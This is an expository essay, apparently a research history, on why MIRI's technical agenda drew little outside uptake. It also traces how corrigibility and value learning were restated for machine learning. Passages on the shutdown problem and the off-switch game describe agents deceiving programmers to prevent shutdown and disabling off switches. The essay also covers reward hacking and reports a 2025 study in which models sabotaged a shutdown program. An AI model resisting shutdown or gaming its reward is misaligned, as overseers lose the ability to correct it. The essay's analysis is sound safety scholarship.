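Muehlhauser drew two lessons from 2013 that are hard to reconcile. The first was that researchers could treat MIRI's problems as ordinary logic, economics or computer science, without mentioning AI risk. He had found earlier academic work related to every problem Yudkowsky had described, such as computer scientists' research on "adjustable autonomy", or how much a system should do without asking a person. But he also thought that people who worked this way often studied neighbouring questions of no discernible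 value to Friendly AI, and that most of the novel progress came from people who had the larger purpose in mind. This weakens his original case for mathematics. A precise statement might attract a mathematician who did not care about the danger, but that mathematician might then solve the wrong part of the problem.

### Where the results appeared

MIRI's publication list is a good guide to the audiences it reached. The table lists the main peer-reviewed venues for its technical work, excluding workshops and a small annual conference on artificial general intelligence.

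| Subject | Venue | Main audience |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checkers that approve their successors | Interactive Theorem Proving, 2015 | Researchers in computer-checked proof |
| Agents that have to predict one another | Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2016 | AI researchers who work with probability |
| Logical induction | Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge, 2017 | Logicians, economists and computer scientists |
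| Inferring what irrational people want | NeurIPS, 2018 | Machine-learning researchers |
| FairBot with a limit on proof length | *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, 2019 | Mathematical logicians |
| Functional decision theory | *Journal of Philosophy*, 2020 | Philosophers |

The 2018 NeurIPS paper is the only one on MIRI's list from the main programme of NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the largest machine-learning conferences, and it is about value learning, not HRAD. MIRI also lists a reinforcement learning paper from a 2019 ICLR workshop. The list covers only MIRI's own papers, so it doesn't indicate how many outsiders used the agenda at these conferences. But a researcher who followed machine learning through them would rarely have come across MIRI's work on HRAD.

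MIRI also usually classified its papers for audiences outside machine learning. Barasz and colleagues filed their paper on FairBot under game theory and logic. The conference version of logical induction, "A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience", is under logic. But MIRI filed "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" under machine learning. It addresses a recognisable problem in learning theory but still got poor reviews in 2016, so putting a theorem in the field's vocabulary was evidently not enough to impress people who worked in it.

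Citation figures are sparse. In June 2026 one scholarly index listed the number 70, apparently a citation count, for the version of the agenda that Soares and Fallenstein published as a book chapter in 2017. That is few for a document meant to open up a field, though the index may have missed citations of the 2014 report, which had a different title. Citations are also a poor measure of importance. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a December 2020 catalogue of research on the safety of transformative AI, warns that they measure at best how much people discuss a paper, and that papers on the borderline of AI safety can dominate the rankings because they have wider audiences.

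"Logical Induction" attracted the most notice of any result. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Stuff That's Happened*, called it a major paper and said it addressed a question his blog's readers had often raised. A session at Cambridge University introduced Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm to an academic audience. This is better evidence of interest than of uptake, because discussing a theorem takes much less time than building on it.

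### Philosophers and game theorists

MIRI's work on decision theory reached philosophy through *functional decision theory*. An agent following this theory asks which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best outcome, instead of which physical action would. The difference matters when something else depends on the same procedure, such as a copy of the agent or an accurate prediction of its choice.

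Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, compared functional decision theory with the two leading theories. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the world, and causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. The title refers to an older puzzle in which Death has predicted whether you will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will look for you there. Suppose you are in Damascus and the trip to Aleppo is expensive. If you are inclined to stay, Death is probably coming to Damascus, so causal decision theory recommends leaving. But once you are inclined to leave, Death is probably going to Aleppo, so it recommends staying. Functional decision theory treats Death's prediction as depending on your decision procedure. Death will find you in whichever city you choose, so the theory recommends staying in Damascus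 and saving the fare.

Soares and Levinstein, an academic philosopher, presented the paper at a workshop in 2017. In November 2019, MIRI announced that the *Journal of Philosophy* had accepted a revised version. The acceptance was a clear success for one of the parts of the agenda least like machine learning. But the theory still depends on logical counterfactuals, and nobody has a general rule for them.

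Another journal had rejected "Functional Decision Theory", a paper on the same theory by Yudkowsky and Soares. One of the journal's referees explained the decision in a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*. After one round of revision, the referee had recommended accepting the paper on condition of further major changes, but the editors turned it down. The referee wanted to explain why the theory had trouble gaining support in academic philosophy and, as a separate matter, why it was wrong.

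In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, posting as wdmacaskill, was mostly negative about the theory and tried to identify what divided academic decision theorists from the online community around MIRI. A critical blog post whose title begins *Functional Decision Theory* asserts that the academic decision theorists who accept the theory can be counted on one hand. That claim is not based on a survey, but no source suggests that many philosophers have accepted the theory.

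Critics have raised substantive objections to functional decision theory. In one well-known case, you must take one of two boxes. An almost infallible predictor Predicted that you would take the right-hand box, so she put a bomb in the left-hand one and left a note telling you so. The right-hand box is safe but costs $100. Functional decision theory recommends taking the left-hand box, because an agent whose procedure chooses it will almost never find a bomb there and will save $100. Many people consider this absurd when the bomb is already in view. Philosophers had therefore taken the theory seriously enough to publish it, review it and look for counterexamples, even if few accepted it.

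FairBot fit into an existing line of research in game theory. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz had introduced "program equilibrium" for games between programs that read each other's code. *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), published in the journal *Theory and Decision*, builds on Tennenholtz's work and proposes programs that, like FairBot, are meant to cooperate even with programs that are not exact copies of themselves. The research has continued in the field now called cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people. One example is the 2022 work by Critch, Dennis and Russell on programs that read each other's code.

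Logicians also published on self-reference and probability, though some had begun before MIRI. Hannes Leitgeb, a philosopher and logician who visited one of the 2013 workshops, had been working on the subject independently and later co-wrote the 2022 paper on self-referential probability.

So the problems could draw academics from other fields, though only a few came, and some of them already cared about AI risk. Researchers took up the problems most in fields where people had worked on a similar question for years and journals would publish an answer. This fits a broader version of the thesis, in which a problem has to be recognisable to *some* research community. On that view, a problem has to be put in machine-learning terms only to attract machine-learning researchers, but they were the people building the systems that worried MIRI.

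### Was the obstacle MIRI itself?

Several facts about MIRI could explain why few people took up its work, even if the form of its problems made no difference. Each explanation is easier to judge if we ask what else it would imply.

MIRI was outside academia and had no doctoral students. A professor who adopts a problem can pass it on to students, who may take it to other universities, but MIRI's workshops mostly reached people too junior to have students of their own. This was evidently not the main obstacle, because similar work did not become popular when an academic published it. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a prominent neural-network researcher, described the self-improving Gödel machine in 2003, and a decade later MIRI still found the topic uncrowded. An academic affiliation may still have helped individual papers.

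The writing was a more definite problem. When Muehlhauser spoke to the leading researchers MIRI wanted as collaborators, perhaps their most common complaint was that the work was not formal enough, or was so unclear that understanding it took more effort than they were willing to make. Good explanations also took a long time to produce. The paper on tiling agents had taken about two months of researchers' time, so MIRI tried a quicker method in which Yudkowsky wrote rough notes in a Facebook group and other people turned them into posts on LessWrong. This left more time for research but produced forum posts, which few academics read for their work.

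The two papers on functional decision theory come close to testing whether a better-written version of the same idea would do much better, as it should if style was the main obstacle. The version with an academic philosopher as co-author got into a leading journal, while the version by two MIRI researchers was rejected elsewhere. The comparison is imperfect because the papers, journals and referees all differed. *Cheating Death in Damascus* also says the theory had developed through largely unpublished dialogue, which would have made it hard for outsiders to follow before then. Better presentation seems to have helped MIRI get published, but it did not persuade most philosophers that the theory was right.

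MIRI's manner may also have put people off. Open Philanthropy described its communication as often "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic" and reported some unprofessional behaviour by its staff. This probably reduced interest in all of MIRI's topics, but it cannot easily explain why HRAD fared so much worse than the rest. If researchers had stayed away mainly because they disliked MIRI or feared being associated with it, they should have avoided its other topics too. But Stuart Russell made value alignment central to his work, and researchers at his Berkeley centre published on value learning and corrigibility.

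Machine-learning researchers may also have stayed away because they never heard about the problems, since MIRI looked for mathematicians and mostly found them. If so, those who did hear about the problems should have been more interested than their colleagues. Steinhardt and Amodei discussed the problems with MIRI at length in 2013 and preferred other work. Christiano helped produce some of MIRI's early results and then moved towards machine learning. Three people are a small and unusual sample, but they had far more exposure to the problems than any advertisement or workshop invitation could have given their colleagues.

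MIRI also deliberately chose uncrowded topics, so few people were working on them in 2014. That choice does not explain why the topics stayed uncrowded after MIRI publicised them, because an uncrowded topic can grow quickly if others can build on the first papers.

MIRI had left verification out of the agenda as too crowded, which makes it a useful comparison. Researchers in this area try to prove, for example, that no sufficiently small change to a picture will alter a neural network's answer. In a comment on the 2020 database, Steinhardt said that two early papers on verifying neural networks, one of which he had co-written, had shown promising ways forward and that many people were now trying to build on them. Machine-learning researchers were therefore willing to work on mathematical guarantees when the guarantees concerned the systems they used. This counts against the idea that they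 avoided MIRI's problems because they disliked proofs. It fits the machine-learning version of the thesis, but it also fits the charge that MIRI's problems were irrelevant, because a proof about an existing network has an obvious application.

MIRI later made uptake harder by withholding its work. By December 2020 it no longer published its research by default. Apart from blog posts, its only 2020 papers in the database were ones it had released as preprints years before. Outsiders cannot build on results they have not seen, so low uptake from this period is weak evidence about the problems themselves. But secrecy cannot explain low uptake in the years immediately after 2014, when MIRI was publishing reports and advertising its problems.

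These explanations, especially the unclear writing and the lack of students, probably account for part of the shortfall. But they apply to MIRI's whole programme, so they do not explain why its topics fared differently. Explaining that requires something specific to HRAD, such as its form or relevance.

### Is a lack of advocates evidence against the work?

Dewey thought the difference between the topics reflected the quality of the ideas. In 2017 he argued that if HRAD were very promising, more AI researchers would have become strong advocates of it, particularly those who already thought carefully about the risks.

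He concluded from their absence that HRAD was less likely to be good basic science, because he expected a reasonable number of outside researchers to recognise good basic science even when its style was unfamiliar. He also thought it was less likely to apply to systems like those of 2017, because useful applications would have made it more interesting to the people who built them. He admitted he did not know how many advocates it would take to change his mind.

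Dewey accepted that MIRI's position outside academia and its way of writing explained some of the lack of interest, but he gave three reasons for thinking they did not explain most of it:

- The external reviewers in 2016 had generally described the papers' aims and results accurately, and some were impressed by parts of the work. If they had been reacting to MIRI's reputation or style, he would have expected cruder and more dismissive reviews.
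- The foundation's technical advisers understood the alignment problem and had discussed MIRI's ideas at length. He was much more confident that their doubts came from technical judgement, and their opinion was probably the most important single piece of evidence for him.
- AI researchers had shown more interest in MIRI's other topics, as Russell and his colleagues had done.

A machine-learning researcher replied that the AI community's response was not very informative, because MIRI's work was not on most people's radar. This is right about most of the field, since the silence of people who have never examined an idea is almost no evidence about its merits. Silence from people who have examined it is stronger evidence the more of them there are. Suppose, for illustration, that half of those who examine a valuable research programme become advocates, compared with one in ten for a poor programme.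 If ten people examine a programme independently, it is about 350 times as likely that none becomes an advocate if the programme is poor than if it is valuable. If only two people examine it, the ratio is about three. The number of people who never looked does not affect either ratio.

Dewey's evidence is closer to the case with two people. His four advisers had written an agenda together, so their judgements were hardly independent. Dai worried that they shared a blind spot, since they all had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches based on it. Another participant in the discussion answered that Christiano had started out on MIRI's approach and knew it as well as anyone outside the institute. That is a good reply about Christiano, but the advisers were still a small and closely connected group.

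Dewey's view of MIRI's decision theory seems at first to contradict his argument. He was "pretty sure" that it was a very significant step forward for philosophical decision theory, yet it had won fewer advocates among professional philosophers than he would have expected. He blamed this on social dynamics and poor communication. Whether he treated neglect as evidence against a piece of work seems to have depended on what he already thought of it.

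Dewey had a principled reason for the difference. He knew of a very small number of philosophers who had evaluated the decision theory seriously, and his confidence rested mostly on conversations with them. He knew of no comparable group of AI researchers who had studied HRAD and admired it. He was therefore applying the same rule to both fields, trusting the people who had looked closely and discounting everyone else. His two views are consistent, but under this rule the lack of advocates adds very little to the advisers' verdict, because the two are largely the same evidence.

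One of his conclusions is also weaker than the other. If philosophers could overlook a major advance in their own subject for social reasons, AI researchers could just as easily overlook good basic science that used unfamiliar logic. His conclusion that HRAD had little application to current systems is safer, because machine-learning researchers know those systems well and have strong incentives to adopt anything that helps.

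Later events narrowed the contrast between the two fields. Dewey had been confident in the decision theory partly because no one had raised good objections to it, but philosophers who studied it later raised some. By Dewey's own rule, philosophers' reluctance now looks less like a social accident, and the neglect of HRAD looks somewhat more like one because logical induction had impressed an outstanding machine-learning researcher.

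His comparison with MIRI's other topics remains the hardest evidence to dismiss, because those topics came from the same institution, with the same reputation. Corrigibility and value learning drew more interest, which he took as a sign that they were more promising. But they were also much easier to restate as problems about learning systems.

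## What happened when corrigibility and value learning were restated for machine learning?

Soares and Fallenstein thought HRAD had the largest number of tractable questions, but outside researchers mostly preferred corrigibility and value learning, two other topics in the same document. By the end of 2016, researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of California, Berkeley, had written papers on how to interrupt a learning system and how a robot could learn what a person wants.

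### The shutdown problem

According to the LessWrong article *Utility indifference*, Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute made the first technical proposal for getting an advanced agent to accept being switched off. He then worked on it with three MIRI researchers. A month after the agenda appeared, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues presented the problem in *Corrigibility* (2015) at a workshop of a major AI conference.

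Their model has three steps. The agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent has a *utility function*, which gives every outcome a number, and it chooses whatever has the highest expected utility, meaning the average weighted by probability. The programmers have written one function for normal work, *U*<sub>N</sub>, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards a safe shutdown, *U*<sub>S</sub>. They want to combine the two so that the agent:

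1. shuts down if someone presses the button;
2. has no reason to prevent the press;
3. has no reason to cause the press;
4. builds other machines only if they obey the button too;
5. otherwise pursues *U*<sub>N</sub>.

The obvious method is to use *U*<sub>N</sub> normally and give the agent a fixed reward for shutting down after the programmers press the button. Suppose it expects 10 from continuing its work. A shutdown reward of 2 gives it a reason to deceive the programmers so that they don't press the button, while a reward of 50 gives it a reason to do something alarming so that they do. A reward of exactly 10 would remove both incentives, but only until the value the agent expected from continuing changed.

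*Utility indifference* adjusts the reward automatically. The combined function is:

*U* = *U*<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses the button

*U* = *U*<sub>S</sub> + *f* if somebody does

The correction term *f* depends on the agent's first action:

*f* = E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | no press] − E[*U*<sub>S</sub> | press]

Here E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | no press] is the normal utility the agent expects if nobody presses the button, and the other term is the shutdown utility it expects if somebody does. If these are 10 and 2, *f* is 8, and the agent expects 10 either way. If it wins a lottery and its expected normal utility rises to 1,000, *f* rises to 998. The agent will therefore never give up normal utility just to change the probability of a press. *f* is fixed by the time the agent chooses its second action, so after a press it maximizes its utility by shutting down properly.

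The formula still fails in two ways. First, an indifferent agent will not accept even a tiny inconvenience to keep its own shutdown working. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machinery stop when someone presses the button would lower normal utility by 0.01. Leaving out this feature would make a shutdown 1,000 points worse according to *U*<sub>S</sub>. The agent leaves it out, because *f* would rise by enough to cancel the 1,000-point loss.

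The second failure involves what Soares and colleagues called managing the news. Under the formula, the agent values a plan by the normal utility it would expect *given that nobody presses the button*. For example, a coin toss might be worth 10 to the agent for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent just watches the coin, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent expects 10 and builds the arm. An agent that could not reach its own button might commit itself to doing damage after every low-utility outcome, so that people would press the button.

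Soares and colleagues thought that a better form of counterfactual reasoning, a topic in decision theory and so part of HRAD, might fix the second failure. They expected the first to be harder to fix. Burden and colleagues later described the paper as demonstrating that every value one could assign to shutdown has bad consequences, but the paper is more cautious. Soares and colleagues had tried a few ways of combining two functions, suspected that no simple combination would work, and called the problem "wide-open".

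### Interruptions that a robot does not learn from

The agent in *Corrigibility* understands what the button does, but a much simpler system can also learn to avoid interruptions because they tend to reduce its reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and brings it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth only about 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended.

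Laurent Orseau, of Google DeepMind, and Armstrong redefined an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's own choices instead of an event in its surroundings. They then called a learning method safely interruptible if, after many interruptions, it still ends up behaving as though nobody will ever interrupt it again.

Whether a method has this property can depend on a small detail. Q-learning and a similar method called Sarsa both keep estimates of how much future reward each action will lead to in each situation. After every step, they move the estimate for the last action towards a new target:

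Q-learning: reward just received + *γ* × value of the *best* next action

Sarsa: reward just received + *γ* × value of the next action *actually taken*

The number *γ* is below 1, so later rewards count for less. If a person forces the robot to stop, Sarsa includes the forced stop in its estimate of what going outside is worth. Q-learning leaves it out, because its target is calculated as if the robot will take the best available action. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. They also fixed Sarsa by having it update on an action the robot would have chosen for itself.

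These guarantees apply only in the long run and in fairly simple environments, where the robot can get from any situation to any other. The operator's override must also fail occasionally at first, or the robot might never explore enough to learn the task. Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker result for an ideal agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No computer could run this agent, which belongs to the same tradition as the ideal reasoners in HRAD. Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether every learning method could be made safe, and mentioned policy search, which adjusts behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. The usual methods for training language models with reinforcement learning are a form of policy search.

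The paper appeared at Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, an established conference, and newspapers reported it as Google's "big red button". By the end of 2017, other machine-learning researchers had extended the idea to groups of agents that learn together and included safe interruptibility in a set of small test environments. The Löbian obstacle never had this kind of uptake. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) called the paper groundbreaking and described its topic as part of corrigibility seen "from a machine learning paradigm".

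### A robot that is unsure what people want

At best, utility indifference produces an agent that does not care whether people switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues looked for an agent that would want people to be able to switch it off. Their robot's only goal is to do what is best for a particular person, but it is unsure what that is. It can take an action without consulting the person, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

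Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that its action is worth +10 to the person and a 30% chance that it is worth −15. The person knows which value is correct.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 | 2.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Announce and wait | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 | 7 |

Waiting is best because the person will stop the action exactly when it would do harm. The robot gains 4.5 over going ahead, which is the harm it expects to avoid. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot facing a perfectly rational person never does worse by waiting, and does strictly better if it thinks the action could be good or bad. They compared this to the standard result that a decision-maker can never expect to lose by getting free information before choosing.

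The result weakens when people make mistakes. Suppose that the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 7 − 11.5*e*, so the robot should still wait if it expects mistakes less than about 39% of the time. If it had been 95% sure that the action was worth +10, it would stop waiting once it expected mistakes more than about 7% of the time. A robot that is completely sure will wait only for a person who never makes mistakes. Refusing to wait can be sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

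The same arithmetic supports the main objection to the approach, which is that the robot relies on its own model of the person. In the 70% case, if the person's judgement is perfect but the robot wrongly believes that she presses the switch at random, it values waiting at only 1.25. That is less than the 2.5 it expects from going ahead, so it disables the switch. Her protests would not help much, since the robot would treat them as noise.

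Soares and colleagues had raised a version of this objection in *Corrigibility*, before the off-switch game existed. They imagined programmers who tell a system to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction and let it work out how. The system would be uncertain about what satisfies people, and would study whether opiates or stimulants work better. But it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it would have no doubt that satisfaction is the goal. Uncertainty therefore protects people only if it covers the mistake the programmers made, which here was the choice of goal.

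Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledged that the robot in their game can learn about the person's wishes only from whether she presses the switch. If it had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself. They also acknowledged that designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless. In their simulations, the robot's usefulness fell more steeply with uncertainty when it had more actions to choose from.

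Other researchers continued to study the game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) puts it into the standard form for games in which one player lacks information. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person first communicates some of her preferences, and the robot uses machine learning to estimate the rest. The paper confirms that the robot will not disable its off switch if the person is fully rational. If she is not, the robot will leave the switch working only if it is uncertain about her preferences, and even then it may not.

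### From inferring goals to training on preferences

The off-switch game builds on earlier research into inverse reinforcement learning, or inferring goals from behaviour. That technique suggested a simple plan in which programmers would collect a large record of human behaviour, such as the internet, infer the values behind it, and train an AI to maximise them. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a researcher's retrospective on the period, calls this plan very naive.

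Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out two flaws in the basic method. A robot that watched people in the morning and adopted their goals would want coffee for itself. It would also learn inefficiently, because watching someone quickly make coffee does little to show it where the spare filters are or what to do when something goes wrong. The researchers proposed a game in which only the person knows the goal and both players are scored on how well they achieve it, which gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn.

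In their example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. Acting alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that assumed she was doing her best would conclude that she strongly preferred staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1.00, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own work and gains 4.1 from the robot's, so a sensible person will deliberately give an imperfect demonstration.

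They also tested this in a simulated navigation task with a simulated person, using 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences for each condition. Demonstrations designed to teach gave the robot a better estimate of the goal than expert demonstrations did, and it performed better afterwards. Working out the best strategies for both players took a lot of computation and assumed that they could agree on a plan beforehand, which the paper called clearly infeasible in reality. Two years later, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reported solving larger games, including a cooking task where the person sometimes waits because picking up an ingredient would mislead the robot. It described the method as still far from handling the real world.

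The approach that spread was simpler. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind had people watch pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour and choose the better one. They trained a neural network, called a reward model, to score clips so that the scores predicted these choices. If the model scored one clip a point higher than the other, it predicted that a person would choose that clip about 73% of the time. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the system to earn high scores. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip this way, although nobody had written a definition of a backflip.

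Some of the agenda's concerns reappeared in this work as practical problems. The researchers trained several reward models and asked people about clips on which the models disagreed, which resembles the agenda's problem of noticing what the training examples leave open. They also saw a small version of the agenda's problem of the smiling mechanical dolls when a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it.

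AI companies later applied the method to language models by having people compare written answers. Many have since added other signals, including automatic checks of mathematics and code, and judgements by AI systems that follow written principles. Value learning in some form entered commercial use, which no part of HRAD did.

However, the off-switch result depends on the system being uncertain about what people want, and this training usually leaves that uncertainty out. The system is trained to maximise the reward model's score, and nothing in the procedure makes it treat that score as an uncertain guess. Language models often ask for clarification or defer to their users, but mainly because developers reward them for doing so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted deference to follow from the system's goal, so that the system would still defer in situations that nobody had trained it for.

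### How much came from MIRI?

The debt to MIRI is clearest in the work on safe interruptibility. Orseau and Armstrong wrote that Armstrong had made the first attempt at the problem and that Soares and colleagues had developed it, and they thanked people at MIRI. Armstrong listed MIRI as one of his two affiliations, and MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) introduced him as a MIRI research associate. Orseau was therefore the paper's only outside author, and his earlier publications on ideal agents made him an unusually receptive outsider.

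Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described their off-switch game as similar in spirit to the shutdown problem and compared their results with those in *Corrigibility*. For instance, their robot gains nothing by waiting if the person presses the switch at random, which they likened to MIRI's indifference result. Their question therefore came at least partly from MIRI, but the idea of a robot that learns its goal from a person came from their own work.

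The work on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning seems to draw very little on MIRI's. The paper that introduced it opens with Wiener's 1960 warning about the purpose put into a machine. Its references include Stuart Russell's 1998 paper on inverse reinforcement learning, a fuller treatment by Andrew Ng and Russell in 2000, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but nothing published by MIRI. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, reproduces the summary of a research grant on value alignment in which Russell had already proposed a cooperative, game-theoretic extension of inverse reinforcement learning. MIRI's agenda had cited Ng and Russell's paper as a good start.

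MIRI may have had some influence that the references don't show, since Bostrom's book discussed Yudkowsky's ideas at length and Russell took part in a series of talks that MIRI helped to organise in 2016. But Russell's group had the method more than a decade before the agenda, and would probably have applied it to AI safety once he became worried about the subject. Value learning is therefore a poor example of outsiders taking up a problem that MIRI had stated, and corrigibility is a better one.

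Academics took up corrigibility and value learning partly because they already had suitable tools, which also changes what the comparison with HRAD can show. Reinforcement learning provided precise descriptions of the learning methods that an interruption might bias, and inverse reinforcement learning provided a way to represent a goal that a machine does not know. Machine learning had no similar tool for logical counterfactuals or naturalized induction, so restating those problems in the field's vocabulary could still have left its researchers with no obvious way to begin.

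The new versions also did not have to be very practical. *The Off-Switch Game* mainly proves results about an imaginary robot with three choices, which required no neural network training, and it is roughly as abstract as the work on FairBot. This counts against a strict form of the machine-learning version of the thesis, in which only problems suited to the field's usual experiments can attract its researchers. Familiar concepts and a respected group may have been enough. But relevance could also explain the difference, since it is much easier to see why a robot should leave its off switch alone than why it should be able to trust a proof by its successor.

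### Is it still the same problem?

The new versions kept parts of the shutdown problem and dropped others. The table compares them with the five conditions in *Corrigibility*.

| Condition | Utility indifference | Safely interruptible learner | Robot in the off-switch game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuts down on request | Yes | Yes, because the override forces it to | Yes, if it has left the switch working |
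| No reason to prevent a press | Fails if people would press after good news | Learns none in the long run, with suitable methods | Holds if it is uncertain and trusts the person's judgement |
| No reason to cause a press | Fails after bad news | Learns none in the long run, with suitable methods | Holds if it trusts the person's judgement |
| Builds only machines that obey | Fails | Not studied | Not studied |
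| Otherwise works normally | Yes, but as if nobody will press | Yes, in the long run | Yes, but less useful if too uncertain |

Safe interruptibility improved on the original proposal in one respect. Q-learning would not build the arm in the coin example, because it averages over heads and tails whether or not someone interrupts it afterwards. But Orseau and Armstrong assumed that the operator had written a correct reward function, and asked only how to keep interruptions from distorting what the robot learned. The original problem assumes that the goal is wrong and that the agent may be clever enough to stop people from fixing it. A robot that acts as if nobody will interrupt it also has no particular reason to keep its button working.

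The off-switch game is closer to the original, since the robot may be wrong about what people want and can disable the switch. But it assumes that the programmers have already given the robot the goal of serving a person and a reasonable model of how that person makes decisions. Much of the difficulty that worried MIRI lies in achieving those two things. None of the new versions addressed the fourth condition, about machines that build other machines, which is where corrigibility comes closest to Vingean reflection.

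Researchers could later test the behaviour directly in language models. In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave models simple mathematics problems and warned them that their computer would shut down before they had finished. Several leading models sometimes disabled the shutdown program and carried on, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. MIRI's argument predicts this, because a system cannot finish its task after someone has switched it off.

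A less worrying possible explanation is that the models, told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, misjudged which instruction mattered more. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that the models they tested complied once told clearly that the shutdown took priority, which makes a general drive for self-preservation a less likely cause. But a corrigible agent, as Soares and colleagues defined it, would at least tolerate a shutdown without such careful wording.

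Experiments of this kind measure how often a model resists under particular conditions, and a developer can use the results to train the next model to resist less. *Corrigibility* sought a reason to expect that an agent will keep accepting correction once it is capable enough to avoid it, and no such measurement can provide one.

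## Why did one machine-learning agenda of 2016 spread more than another?

Academics had restated corrigibility and value learning with tools they already used. In 2016 MIRI itself tried writing for machine-learning researchers. On 4 May MIRI (2016) announced that half its team, Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, would spend at least the next year mainly on the new question of how to make advanced AI safe if it was built with techniques like those already in use. MIRI released the full agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, on 27 July. Five weeks earlier, researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley had released *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

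MIRI expected the new problems to suit collaboration with machine-learning researchers better than its work on logical uncertainty did. In its strategy update that August, MIRI (2016) gave the agenda's potential to encourage more alignment work in that community as one of several reasons for pursuing it. This was close to predicting that tractable machine-learning problems would draw researchers. The two agendas shared several problems, but only *Concrete Problems* became a standard reference.

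### Olah's argument for starting from real systems

Olah announced *Concrete Problems* in June 2016 and called for grounding safety concerns in real machine-learning research. He described the paper's five problems as minor at the time but important for future systems, and said the machine-learning community had already thought quite a bit about most of them.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) defined an accident as a case where a designer had a certain task in mind, but the system built for it did something harmful and unexpected. They thought researchers could discuss such accidents without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it could make the discussion needlessly speculative. They expected the same faults to matter more as systems became more capable and autonomous. Researchers who feared superintelligence could therefore work on the same problems as those who thought the idea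 absurd.

Many researchers at the time were closer to the second view. Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, watched four White House symposia on AI that summer. In the introduction to an interview with Dario Amodei, Conn (2016) recalled that researchers often insisted that talks should cover only short-term issues. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) mentions a different doubt among many machine-learning researchers, who wondered how much safety research anyone could do yet. *Concrete Problems* answered both doubts, so its success does not show which had kept people away.

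Olah's argument depends on the problems staying much the same as systems improve. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues gave a reason to doubt this in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. If programmers reward a system for its score in a video game, a better learner is more likely to find a glitch that produces a huge score and stop playing the game as intended. A safety method can therefore pass every test on weak systems because those systems never find the loophole. Taylor and colleagues considered a solution unsatisfactory if it worked on modern systems but would predictably fail on much more capable ones.

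Other critics thought the paper was too far from real systems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) matches three of the five problems with real-world cases and looks for aspects of each case that existing frameworks do not adequately address.

### Five problems and eight

Amodei and colleagues illustrated their problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices. The table sets them beside MIRI's eight.

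| *Concrete Problems* | MIRI's agenda | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is quicker | Impact measures: a system that builds a house should not strip nearby houses for materials | Very close |
| Reward hacking: a robot rewarded for seeing no mess closes its eyes | Generalizable environmental goals: a system should put a sandwich in the room, not fool the camera | Close; MIRI thought reward hacking came from failing to specify such goals |
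| Scalable oversight: people cannot inspect every room in detail | Informed oversight: a reader cannot tell whether a system's story is plagiarised | Partial; one concerns costly feedback, the other hidden faults |
| Distributional shift: habits learned in an office are dangerous in a factory | Inductive ambiguity identification: a system should ask when its examples leave the answer open | The same technical challenge, according to MIRI |
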